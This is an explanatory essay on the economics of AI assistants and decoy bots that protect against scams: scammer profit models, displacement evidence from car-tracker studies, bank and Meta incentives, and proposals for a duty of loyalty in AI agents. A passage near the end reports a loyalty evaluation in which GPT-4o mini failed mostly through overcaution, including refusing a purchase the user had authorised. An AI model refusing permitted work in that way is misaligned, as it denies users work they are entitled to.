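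Reporting the account details that decoys obtain can cost a scammer far more than the computing the decoys waste. Suppose we add 50 decoys to the illustration with C at 2 cents, wasting $1 of the scammer's money. If 17.7 per cent of them obtain account details, as in the email study, banks receive about nine reports. If three of those reports each stop a $2,500 payment, the scammer loses $7,500.

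Cheaper conversation may even help decoys get scammers to disclose their mule accounts. When Satyam and colleagues cut a simulated scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, the scammer earned more and stopped abandoning conversations, but the disclosure rate rose from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent. The simulated scammers had 50 mule accounts and could not replace them, so every campaign ended when the accounts ran out. Real scammers recruit new mules, so their losses depend on how quickly they can do so.

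AI also lets scammers contact more people, so decoys make up a smaller share of their targets. With the same number of decoys among eight times as many targets, the simulated scammer had 3,934 conversations before running out of accounts, compared with 1,077. The decoys still found all the accounts, but many more victims had paid by then.

Scammers use up mule accounts quickly, so an account number that takes a decoy a week to obtain may be useless by the time the bank sees it. Cryptocurrency addresses are less useful to report than bank accounts, since scammers can create new ones for almost nothing. A scammer who recognises a decoy could give it an innocent person's account number, so banks need to check each report before freezing an account.

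Siadati and colleagues say the company passed the details to financial institutions and the authorities, but they don't report how many accounts the banks closed or how much money this saved. Commonwealth Bank in Australia feeds Apate's findings into its fraud controls in near real time. The bank's customers lost 76 per cent less to scams in the second half of the 2025 financial year than in the first half of 2023, when losses peaked. Zhang points out that the bank introduced other protections over the same period, so the fall cannot be credited to Apate alone.

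### Risks to users and bystanders

A scammer who discovers they have been talking to a decoy may want revenge, and may already know the user's name, phone number and address. An assistant that ran decoys from its user's own accounts could expose the user to threats or a flood of calls. Invented identities are safer, but the assistant can't use them to take over a conversation that a scammer has already begun with the user.

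Decoys will also sometimes engage innocent people. The TPG pilot reported 98 per cent accuracy in detecting scam traffic. If this means that 2 per cent of the diverted calls were legitimate, about 5,600 legitimate calls reached a bot. A person who has texted the wrong number loses only a few minutes to a decoy, but someone calling about a medical appointment could lose much more. TokenTrap is designed to stop when the other side may be legitimate, but this works only if it detects that possibility.

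A decoy that keeps a trafficked worker in a scam compound talking for a month wastes some of the syndicate's labour, but the syndicate may punish the worker for bringing in no money. A decoy that gets the account details and ends the conversation quickly puts the worker at less risk of punishment.

Users have little reason to pay for a decoy of their own, because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. In the illustration, a single decoy removes $20 of the scammer's $5,200 profit when people conduct the conversations, and 2 cents of $24,980 when AI does. Satyam and colleagues conclude that isolated operators can collect useful information, but that disrupting scams widely requires organisations to coordinate. A phone company can divert suspicious calls from all of its customers, and a bank can block the accounts that the decoys find. Apate sells its service to such institutions and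 has no app for the public.

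## What happens when only some people have an assistant

People will not all get an assistant at once, so for years only some of scammers' targets would have one. That could also change the risk for people without one.

### Cheaper attacks and better defence together

The illustration starts from Herley's main example, in which one person in 100 is viable, a success gains the scammer nine times what a failed attempt costs, and the scammer has the 90 per cent classifier. The required slope is then 11, and 0.34 per cent of people become victims. The other cases below use the same formulas.

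If AI cuts C to a tenth and leaves the gain unchanged, the slope falls to 1.1 and the share of people who become victims rises to 0.80 per cent. If half the population then gets assistants that cut the density of viable targets among their users by 90 per cent, density is 0.1 per cent in that half and still 1 per cent in the other. Scammers who can't see who has an assistant face the average density of 0.55 per cent, which raises the slope to 2.0.

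| | Required slope | Viable people pursued | Victims, share of population | Scammer's profit (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 34% | 0.34% | 1 |
| AI cuts C tenfold | 1.1 | 80% | 0.80% | 3.1 |
| Half the population also has assistants | 2.0 | 70% | 0.38% | 1.4 |
| Everyone has an assistant | 11.1 | 34% | 0.03% | 0.1 |

Giving assistants to half the population undoes most of the damage, but there are still more victims than before AI, and the scammer earns 40 per cent more. About 56 per cent coverage would bring the number of victims back to its pre-AI level. With full coverage, the tenfold fall in the density of viable people cancels the tenfold fall in cost. The scammer again finds about a third of viable people, but there are only a tenth as many of them.

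The victim rate falls by 0.42 percentage points as the first half of the population adopts an assistant and by another 0.35 points as the second half does, with no tipping point.

### People who go without

When scammers can't see who has an assistant, people without assistants also benefit. The average target is less promising, so scammers raise their cut-off for pursuing someone and drop some people who would have paid. The table shows the risk for someone without an assistant.

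| Cost of a failed attempt | Nobody has an assistant | Half do, and scammers cannot tell who | Half do, and scammers can tell who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cost | 0.34% | 0.23% | 0.34% |
| A tenth of the old cost | 0.80% | 0.70% | 0.80% |
| Free | 1% | 1% | 1% |

At the old cost, other people's assistants cut this person's risk by about a third. At the new cost they cut it by only 13 per cent, and when attempts are free they don't cut it at all, because the scammer pursues everybody. AI therefore weakens the protection people get from others' caution.

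If scammers can tell who has an assistant, they treat the two halves as separate populations. They skip most of the people with assistants and pursue the others as they would if assistants did not exist. The spillover disappears, and at the new cost 0.42 per cent of the whole population become victims instead of 0.38 per cent.

Users' own risk falls from 0.07 to 0.03 per cent when their assistant is visible, because a scammer who knows about it seldom bothers to test it. An assistant that answers its user's calls or questions strangers by message reveals itself, while one that only reads messages and checks payments can stay hidden. People without an assistant could also pretend to have one, for instance in a voicemail greeting. If enough of them did, scammers could no longer rely on such signals.

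### When scammers can handle only so many victims

In these calculations, giving some people assistants never makes anyone else worse off, because a scammer in Herley's model already pursues everyone worth pursuing and has no reason to try harder with one person when another is protected. Displacement in the strict sense requires a limit on scammers' capacity, such as a shortage of workers or money mules. AI eases the shortage of workers but does much less to ease the shortage of mules.

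At the new attack cost, scammers could profitably find about 8,000 victims in a population of a million. Suppose they have only enough mule accounts for 1,000. Each person's risk is then 1 in 1,000. If half the population gets hidden assistants, 5,500 viable people remain, 5,000 of them without an assistant. Scammers still defraud 1,000 people, but about 909 of them are now in the unprotected half, where the risk rises to 1 in 550. If the assistants were visible, that risk would rise to almost 1 in 500.

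In this example, the number of victims doesn't change until about 88 per cent of people have assistants. Below that level, assistants only change who loses money. Closing mule accounts would reduce the number of victims from the start. Real scams probably lie between this example and the earlier one, since scammers can pay to recruit more mules and need fewer of them when victims pay in cryptocurrency.

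Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, studied an extreme form of this competition, which they call the weakest-target game. Each of N people chooses a level of protection, e, and a level of insurance, s, both between 0 and 1. Insurance here means anything that reduces the loss from a successful attack, such as keeping backups. The attacker always succeeds against whoever has the least protection and leaves everyone else alone. The person with the least protection ends up with

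M − pL(1 − s) − be − cs

where M is what they had to begin with, p the chance of an attack, L the loss, and b and c the unit costs of protection and insurance. Everybody else gets M − be − cs.

No fixed set of choices is stable in this game. If everyone has the same protection, each person can escape attack by buying slightly more. If one person has clearly less than the rest, the others can save money by cutting back to just above that level, and then the weakest can cheaply overtake them. In the only equilibrium, people choose at random, and in almost all cases they spend more on protection than is best for the group. A planner would leave one person with no protection, insured if insurance is worth its price, and have everyone else buy a tiny amount. Grossklags and colleagues call people left unprotected in this way "sacrificial lambs", and suggest that a decoy computer could take their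 place.

As an invented example, suppose that ten people each face an expected loss of $100 if they are the weakest, and that full insurance costs $50. In equilibrium each person bears an average cost of $50, or $500 for the group. The planner's solution costs about $50 in total, because only the one target needs insurance. Most of the difference is spent on trying not to be the weakest.

Fraud resembles this game only when scammers have limited capacity. A scammer with cheap software and plenty of accounts will target more than the weakest person. Protection can also defeat an attack outright, as it can in another version of the game by Grossklags and colleagues. In that version, if full protection costs no more than full insurance, everyone choosing full protection is a stable outcome and the attacker gets nothing. So a cheap assistant that stops scams could spread to everyone, whereas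 one that only diverts scammers to other people would leave its users competing to be better protected than others.

### What hidden and visible car trackers did

Car theft provides the best-known test of whether hidden protection helps other people. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Thieves can't see which cars have one, so they are no less likely to target a car that does.

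*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack was on sale, and less in the rest of the state. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of their working paper, every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. The owner and insurer got less than 10 per cent of the total benefit. Other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that car thieves did not simply switch to them.

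Car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles after LoJack arrived, though other things may have contributed. Even the estimate of one theft prevented a year for every three devices implies that most of the prevented thefts were of other people's cars, because three cars do not normally suffer a theft a year between them.

Herley's model cannot produce an effect that large from lower density alone. LoJack's coverage in the American study was only about 2 per cent. If 2 per cent of people had hidden assistants, the risk for everyone else would fall by about 1 per cent at the old attack cost and by less at the new one. LoJack did more because the consequences of stealing the wrong car could be so serious for a thief. Police were three times as likely to make an arrest when the stolen car had a tracker, and in Los Angeles the signals led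 them to 53 "chop shops", workshops that break up stolen cars for parts, so stealing one protected car could put a whole business at risk.

An assistant that quietly blocks a payment has no spillover like LoJack's, because the scammer loses only a few cents or dollars and moves on to someone else. To create one, the assistant would also have to report the receiving account, so that a scammer who targeted one user would risk losing money taken from many victims.

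In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had LoJack. Ford installed it free of charge in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised the fact. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to see what happened:

| | Change in theft risk | Change in thefts a year | Standard error (thefts) |
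|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with LoJack | −48% | −119 | 2 |
| Same models, states without LoJack | +52% | +22 | 5 |
| Other models, LoJack states | −8% | −298 | 236 |
| Other models, states without LoJack | +5% | +42 | 49 |

The 22 extra thefts are equal to 18 per cent of the 119 thefts that LoJack prevented. Theft risk for the same models rose by 156 per cent in the nearest states, those within 320 kilometres. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that the trade in stolen parts explains the pattern, because a dealer who needs parts for one model can't use parts from another.

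The 18 per cent figure excludes any displacement to other models, and the estimates in the last two rows are too imprecise to show whether there was any. The true change for other models in the LoJack states could be anything from about 760 fewer thefts to 165 more, so the data can't rule out that every prevented theft moved to another car. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier draft, concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. The published version is stronger evidence that displacement happened than that it was small.

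In Mexico, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service after the first year, and only 60 per cent did. Theft risk was 51 per cent lower in the first year and 44 per cent lower in the second, so owners who let the service lapse seem to have kept much of the benefit. Thieves could see the model but not whether its owner had paid. Similarly, scammers might avoid all of a bank's customers if they know that most of them have an assistant.

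Near-universal protection can reduce crime even if criminals can tell who has it. The European Union required all new cars to have an engine immobiliser, which stops a car from starting without its own key. Thieves could guess from a car's age whether it had one, and some switched to older cars. Allowing for this, *The engine immobiliser*, by van Ours and Vollaard, estimates that the rule cut car theft by 40 per cent. Their earlier working paper had put the reduction at 50 per cent. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, a total cost of €1,700.

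### Does crime usually move?

Criminologists have mostly found less displacement than feared. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) combined studies of large areas and found no significant overall evidence that crime moved elsewhere or that the benefits of prevention spread. But the review dealt with movement between places, and many older evaluations were not designed to detect displacement of any kind. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* notes that researchers know far less about how offenders change targets and tactics, the changes that matter for online fraud.

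The reassuring results for street crime may not apply to fraud, because a scammer can reach a new target just by dialling the next number, whereas a burglar who avoids one district has to travel to another and learn his way around it. Scammers' apparent move to American victims after China banned cryptocurrency trading suggests that distance does little to hold them back.

Evidence from homes is closer to the case of unequal protection. In *Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave*, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2006) studied how rising crime in Argentina affected rich and poor households. They asked people in Buenos Aires to recall crimes between 1990 and 2001, as Lucas Ronconi's comment on the study explains. Street robbery rose by similar amounts for rich and poor, but home robbery rose mainly among the poor, while the rich were adding more alarms and private guards.

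The contrast between home and street makes displacement plausible, because an alarm protects a house but not a person on the street. The contrast is not proof, since the survey relied on memory and robbers may have had other reasons to choose poorer homes. *Alarming Behavior*, a dissertation on American burglar alarms, also finds that alarms divert some burglaries to homes without them, though it concludes that their overall effect on society is probably positive.

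### Who would have an assistant first

The calculations so far assume that people with assistants were as likely as anyone else to be viable before getting one. That may well be wrong, because people who install scam protection have already thought about scams.

The American Do Not Call registry offers a precedent. It opened in June 2003 and gave telemarketers a list of people not to call. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, by Goh, Hui and Png, examines registrations after enforcement began that October. Where the first wave of registrations had been 1 per cent larger, later registrations were 3.1 per cent higher. A summary of the study published by HKUST (2017), a Hong Kong university, describes the likely mechanism. The people who registered first were the least receptive to telemarketing, so those still off the list were better prospects on average. Telemarketers called them more,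 and some of them then registered too.

This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured registrations and inferred the extra calls. If they are right, early adoption by wary people makes everyone else more attractive to callers. The extra calls would also give those people a reason to get an assistant, although someone in the middle of a romance scam may not find the attention a nuisance.

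The number of victims could depend heavily on who gets the assistants. Suppose the new attack cost, hidden assistants and half coverage stay the same, but the population is divided into a wary half, in which 0.5 per cent are viable, and a trusting half, in which 1.5 per cent are. If the wary half gets the assistants, 0.59 per cent of the whole population still become victims, about three times the 0.19 per cent who do if the trusting half gets them.

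Income and education probably affect adoption too. *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?* matched registered phone numbers to local statistics and found more sign-ups in areas with higher incomes and more education, and fewer in areas with more Latino residents and more people isolated by language. The registry was free, so price cannot explain the gap, and a paid assistant might well spread even less evenly. But these differences are between areas and may not hold between individuals, and refusing sales calls takes less trust than letting software read one's messages.

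Richer people also have more to lose, so their adoption is more useful than a count of victims would show. Suppose both halves of the population are equally likely to be viable, but a victim in the richer half loses three times as much, with the average gain unchanged. If the richer half gets the assistants, total losses fall by 76 per cent, compared with 52 per cent when adoption is unrelated to wealth. The risk for the poorer half also falls a little further, from 0.70 to 0.59 per cent, because scammers now expect less from the average target. But total losses do not reflect that losing $2,000 can harm a poor household more than losing $20,000 harms a rich one.

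The gap between who needs an assistant and who has one may be widest among older people. They tend to adopt new software later than the young, and many have a lifetime's savings that a scammer could take. If the people who could lose the most are among the last to get an assistant, early adoption could prevent many small frauds but leave most of the money exposed. An adult child who set up an assistant for a parent might therefore prevent more loss than one who only installed it for themselves.

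### The assumptions that matter most

The main result, 0.38 per cent with half coverage, assumes that nothing a scammer can observe helps predict who is protected. If younger and richer people have most of the assistants, a scammer who can guess age and income from a profile can also guess roughly who has one. The more accurate those guesses are, the smaller the spillover, even if the scammer can't detect the software itself.

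The 90 per cent is also an assumption, because tests of detectors measure how many scams they recognise, not how many users they protect. If assistants reduced their users' viability by only half, and half the population had one, victims would make up 0.57 per cent of the population. Scammers would have good reason to change their scams to make assistants less effective. They might also abandon conversation and return to stolen cards, where the victim's assistant has nothing to detect until the money has gone.

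The size of the gain has a modest effect on the share of people who become victims. When half the population has an assistant, halving the gain lowers that share from 0.38 to 0.31 per cent, and doubling it raises the share to 0.45 per cent. A cheaper attempt should also raise the net gain slightly, but that adds only about 0.01 percentage points. Scammers' gains would fall if they competed for the same victims and rise if they learned to take more from each one. Neither change would affect the number of victims as much as giving the assistants to the wrong half of the population.

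## Why loyal protection is undersupplied

The companies best placed to build a protective assistant, pay for it and put up with its mistakes may gain little from it. Anderson's *Economics* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, attributes many security failures to wrong incentives rather than technical errors, and warns of trouble when the people who guard a system don't suffer when it fails. Fraud fits this description because victims of authorised scams often bear the loss themselves, while banks, phone companies and platforms control most of the places where someone could interrupt the scam.

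### What a minute of attention costs

Before assistants, ordinary people's main protection was advice, which they mostly ignored. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring it is usually rational. Advice costs everyone effort all the time, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If each victim suffers harm H, and following the advice lowers a person's yearly risk by Δp, the advice is worth following on average only if

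cost of following it < Δp·H

Herley complains that security specialists ask only whether Δp is above zero, a test that almost any advice passes. One American agency offered the public 51 tips, each leading to at least one more page of text.

Users are advised, for example, to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users a year and that each victim spent 10 hours clearing up, an average of 2.22 minutes per user. Inspecting addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long, even if it prevents all phishing. With 180 million American adults online and an hour of their time valued at $14.50 (twice the minimum wage), following the advice would cost $15.9 billion a year to save $96 million worth of time. Herley calls users' effort an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose choice causes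 it. Users also had little money at stake. American phishing losses were about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks refunded most of that.

This argument is weaker for authorised fraud, where losses are larger and refunds less certain. As an illustration, the FTC's very conservative estimate of $31.3 billion in consumer fraud losses for 2024 is about $118 for each of roughly 265 million American adults. Herley's minute a day costs $88 a year, so it would have to prevent three-quarters of those losses to be worthwhile. At the FTC's upper estimate of $195.9 billion, it would have to prevent only 12 per cent. Whether the minute is worthwhile now depends on how many victims never report their losses, whereas in 2009 the cost was so far above the benefit that better data could hardly have changed the conclusion.

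The average loss also matters less when a loss could be ruinous. Herley rightly objects to frightening people with worst cases that almost never happen, but people sensibly pay more than their average loss to insure a house. Someone who could lose a retirement fund has the same reason to pay for protection, unlike Herley's phishing victim, who loses 10 hours and gets the money back.

An assistant changes the balance of costs and benefits mainly by saving the user's attention. Suppose it reads 10,000 messages a year at $3 per 1,000, the low end of Heiding and colleagues' range, and gives one false warning a week, which takes the user a minute to deal with. The software costs $30 a year and the user's time $12.60, so the assistant is worthwhile if it prevents at least 36 per cent of the average loss. It can also warn mainly people who are already in a suspicious conversation. Herley expected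 education aimed at people at risk to be far better value than advice to everyone.

But with three false warnings a day, the user's time would cost $265 a year, three times the cost of the advice. Herley found no evidence that browser warnings about faulty security certificates had ever saved anyone, and concluded that practically all were false alarms. An assistant that interrupted too often could end up the same way. People who believe that only fools fall for scams will also estimate their own expected loss at well below $118, and may not want the assistant at any price.

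### How much protection is worth buying

Security economists often cite a rule that nobody should spend more than 37 per cent of an expected loss on preventing it. The rule comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. In their model, a firm has a probability v of suffering a loss L, and spending z on security lowers that probability to S. The firm chooses z to maximise

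(v − S)·L − z

In one of the two families of functions they study, each additional dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The expected loss after spending z is then vL·e^(−az), where a measures how effective the spending is, and the best amount to spend is

z* = ln(a·vL)/a

However effective the protection (a), the optimal amount to spend on it never exceeds vL/e, or about 37 per cent of the expected loss. This is because a small sum removes most of the risk when protection is very effective, and spending heavily on ineffective protection is a waste.

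With an expected loss of $118, the ceiling is about $43, which happens to be the cost of the assistant in the example. The best amount to spend can be lower than this 37 per cent ceiling, and when a·vL is below 1 the firm should spend nothing. The result also assumes that buyers can choose any amount of protection, whereas people usually buy an assistant at a fixed price or not at all. An $80 assistant that prevented the whole $118 loss would be worth buying, even though $80 is 68 per cent of the loss.

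The model also includes only the buyer's own loss. If a bank bears a fifth of its customers' fraud losses, its spending ceiling is about 7 per cent of the total. A bank that followed the model could still spend far too little from its customers' point of view.

### Leaving the effort to others

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) deals with security that depends on several people. It distinguishes cases where safety depends on everyone's combined effort, on the least careful person or on the most careful one. Florêncio and Herley's crowd, in which an attack stops when it no longer pays overall, is closest to the first case. Each person i receives

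bᵢ·P(X) − cᵢxᵢ

where X is everyone's combined effort, P(X) the chance that the system stays safe, bᵢ what safety is worth to that person, xᵢ their own effort and cᵢ its cost per unit. People add effort only until their own benefit from a little more of it, bᵢ·P′(X), falls to cᵢ. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost is willing to go on longest and does all the work, while everyone else contributes nothing. A planner would count the benefit to everybody and ask for more effort.

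Free riding is a bigger problem for reporting scams than for blocking them. Blocking a payment mostly benefits the user, since other people's assistants gave non-users only modest protection in the earlier calculations. But a user who spends 10 minutes reporting a mule account gives up about $2.40 of time mostly to protect strangers, and gets none of the benefit even if the report saves later victims $500. People may therefore buy assistants to block scams but not bother to report them. An assistant that filed reports automatically, with its user's permission, would largely solve this problem because reporting would take the user almost no effort.

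### Banks and phone companies

Banks lose money to fraud, but not in proportion to what their customers lose. Herley observed that support calls could cost a bank more than theft. Wells Fargo had 48 million customers, and if a tenth of them needed a $10 password reset, the bank would spend $48 million, nearly as much as the whole country lost to phishing. Questioning many payments creates similar costs and annoys honest customers.

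In the earlier example, delaying each suspicious payment for a day saved customers an average of $200. A bank that bore 12 per cent of the losses would save itself only $24, and would have to pay the staff who answer complaints out of that. If it delayed every large first payment, it would save its customers $5 per payment and itself 60 cents. The bank that receives the money has the best view of the mule's account, but it has even less reason to act because the victim is another bank's customer.

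Phone companies generally don't bear the loss when a scammer deceives one of their customers, and they earn money from carrying calls. They still have some reason to act, since people who stop answering unknown numbers use the phone less, and a company that filters calls well may attract customers. TPG's decision to divert suspected scam calls to Apate's bots shows that these incentives can be enough for a trial, but a company acting on them will do much less than would be worthwhile for the victims.

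### Platforms that earn money from scams

Social media companies can earn money directly from fraud by selling advertisements to scammers. In late 2025, Reuters described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (the articles are collected on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. That figure includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so it overstates the income from scams. Meta also estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud. Scammers pay for advertising out of what they take, so victims presumably lose more to these scams than Meta earns from the advertisements.

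According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. That threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as keeping a fraudulent one. This might be true for Meta, which loses revenue from every ban and bears little of the victims' losses, but it is unlikely to be true for its users. Large advertisers could get more than 500 strikes for breaking the rules without losing their accounts.

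Meta charged advertisers more to win its advertising auctions if they seemed suspicious but fell below the cut-off. This raises scammers' costs, which are C in Herley's profit equation. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But the scams that can best afford the higher price are those that take the most from each victim, and Meta earns more from each scam advertisement it still sells.

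In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions costing more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, about $135 million. Meta estimated that scam advertisements with a higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, about 26 times that limit. According to the document containing that estimate, this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

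Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have done more to stop scam advertisements. The company estimated that 19 per cent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. When staff later found 800 accounts that had produced $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month, the enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million. One employee said that "the revenue impact is too high" to punish the large agencies involved.

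Stone replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10 per cent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", but declined to give a newer figure. He said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. That is plausible, because Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 to 7.3 per cent within a year, which would be difficult under such a tight limit. Stone also said that the China team was always temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

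Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. Neither figure shows how much fraud remained. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about scam messages, and users who get no answer may stop reporting. The 134 million removals can't be compared with Meta's estimate that users saw 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day, because one advertisement can appear many times.

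Several lawsuits have followed. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first American state to sue Meta over scam advertising, after a similar suit by Santa Clara County in California. The state alleges that Meta helped fraudsters design their advertisements and reach vulnerable people, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, published by the Attorney General's Office. A central dispute in these cases is whether Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what others post, covers paid advertisements. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's argument that the law does not give Meta such sweeping immunity. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's argument that its terms never promised "the impossible task" of keeping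 all misleading content from users.

In August, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing another case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. Two financial professionals brought the case after scammers impersonated them in ads. If courts accept such arguments, lawsuits will do little to change the calculation in Meta's documents.

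Meta's systems already estimate how likely each advertiser is to be fraudulent. Sharing these estimates with users' assistants would be cheap and could help a great deal, but it would discourage people from clicking on ads that Meta has chosen to keep selling.

### What the assistant's maker gains

The company that makes the assistant may have conflicts of interest. Anderson explains that many online services are free because information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and companies earn money from advertising or a related business instead. An AI assistant is more expensive to provide because every message it reads uses computing power. If users won't pay for that, the company has even more reason to sell something else.

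Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent can buy from other shops without the customer leaving the Amazon app. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), points out that this convenience also gives Amazon data about its competitors' sales and a chance to favour its own advertisers. It adds that customers do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. The example shows that Amazon has a motive to steer customers, but it is not evidence that Amazon does so.

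Commissions could weaken fraud protection even if no one intends it. Suppose an assistant's maker earns $300 for each user it refers to an investment platform, and the platform turns out to be a fraud that takes $20,000 from each user. The commission is only 1.5 per cent of the user's loss, but it gives the maker a financial reason not to investigate the platform.

Access to users' data creates a similar conflict. The access to mail, chats and accounts that lets an assistant track a scam would also be extremely valuable for advertising. Users can't tell from the permissions an assistant requests whether its maker wants to protect them or profile them.

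A maker may also design its assistant to give too few warnings. Users notice when an assistant wrongly delays a payment, but may never learn that it kept a scammer away. In a hypothetical example, a false alarm costs the user $5 in inconvenience and makes one user in 100 cancel a subscription worth $100 to the maker, so each false alarm costs the maker $1 on average. Preventing a $20,000 loss persuades a user to stay subscribed, which is worth $100 to the maker. The user would accept up to 4,000 false alarms for each loss prevented, but the maker would accept only 100.

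Competition might correct this if users could switch assistants easily. Anderson cites a result by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian that a software company's value equals what it would cost all its customers to switch. An assistant that has spent years learning its user's habits would be especially hard to replace, so its maker could be somewhat disloyal without losing many users.

### The case for user-controlled agents

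Kapoor and colleagues conclude from such incentives that platform agents will win by default. The platforms already have the users and the data, they must earn back billions spent on AI, and they can buy or undercut newcomers. The researchers propose agents that users control. If both sides of a transaction had such an agent, the platform between them would have less power to arrange the market for its own benefit. An agent could also read a platform for its user and show them only what they came for, without targeted advertising. On a social network, that would remove scam advertisements along with legitimate ones, which is one reason a platform might block the agent.

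Kapoor and colleagues therefore call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Fraud protection needs access to the platforms themselves, because an independent assistant can't follow a scam from a dating site to a messaging app if either company blocks it. But even with free computing power, someone would have to maintain the assistant, answer complaints and keep up with new scams.

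US Senator Mark Warner took up part of this idea in the AI AGENT Act, which he introduced in July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under the June draft, according to a summary from Warner's office (2026), agents would get secure access to online platforms, owe their users a duty of loyalty and face limits on the commercial use of user data. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) hopes that independent agents could check facts at scale and help people get past manipulative website designs. Goodman warns that without such agents, platforms that now influence what people see could come to control what they do.

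### Testing and promising loyalty

Buyers who can't tell a loyal assistant from a disloyal one have no reason to pay more for loyalty. *Loyal Agents*, a joint project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, aims to address this by creating a neutral rating service. Participants in a workshop described in Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* discussed who could certify loyalty but disagreed about how to define it. They debated whether an agent need only avoid harming its user or must actively advance the user's interests. Some favoured three levels of loyalty, and others a simpler pass-or-fail standard.

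*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a test built for the project. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, a contract listing its duties to the user and a file stating what it was allowed to do. The model responded to 47 scenarios, and another OpenAI model judged its answers. GPT-4o mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. Most failures came from too much caution, such as refusing a purchase the user had clearly authorised.

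Only three scenarios tested whether a commission influenced the model's advice. In one, the agent had to recommend a television while earning 3 per cent on certain sales. The model passed all three, but with so few tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 63 per cent. The experiment shows that a model can usually follow a loyalty contract, but it didn't test whether a company would write one, or whether a model would remain loyal if its maker had trained it to increase sales. The experiment's scenarios covered purchases, kickbacks and data use, but not attempts by a scammer to deceive the user.

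Greenwood also examined the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no express duty of loyalty in any of them. Under these terms, users generally bear the risk of relying on the answers, usually even if they pay for a better version. Such terms are standard business practice and needn't be a sign of bad faith. Even Consumer Reports, a partner in the project, states in its user agreement that it has no fiduciary relationship with users, meaning no legal duty to put their interests first.

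Companies that sell software to lawyers often accept limited duties of this kind, because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal right to keep client communications confidential. Greenwood infers that the makers of consumer assistants could also choose to accept such duties. But law firms know exactly what they need and can refuse to buy software without it. Few people read a chatbot's terms, so its maker faces much less market pressure.

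Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose the duty by law, beginning with sectors such as finance and healthcare. It would fall on the companies that develop and run the agents, since software has no money to pay damages. They propose four obligations:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that seriously harm their interests
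- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

They don't think disclosure alone would be enough, because users can't see the options an agent rejected. Private lawsuits wouldn't be enough either, since the harm is hard to notice and usually small for each person. So they also want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC.

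These obligations would forbid a maker from ignoring a scam to earn a commission, but they wouldn't make the assistant any better at detecting scams. The fourth would do little against authorised fraud, because a deceived user will readily consent. A strict duty might also discourage companies from offering protection at all if they feared liability for every missed scam. Kolt (2026), a co-author of Kapoor's, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. On that view, a duty of loyalty needs a technical way to check whether an agent complies.

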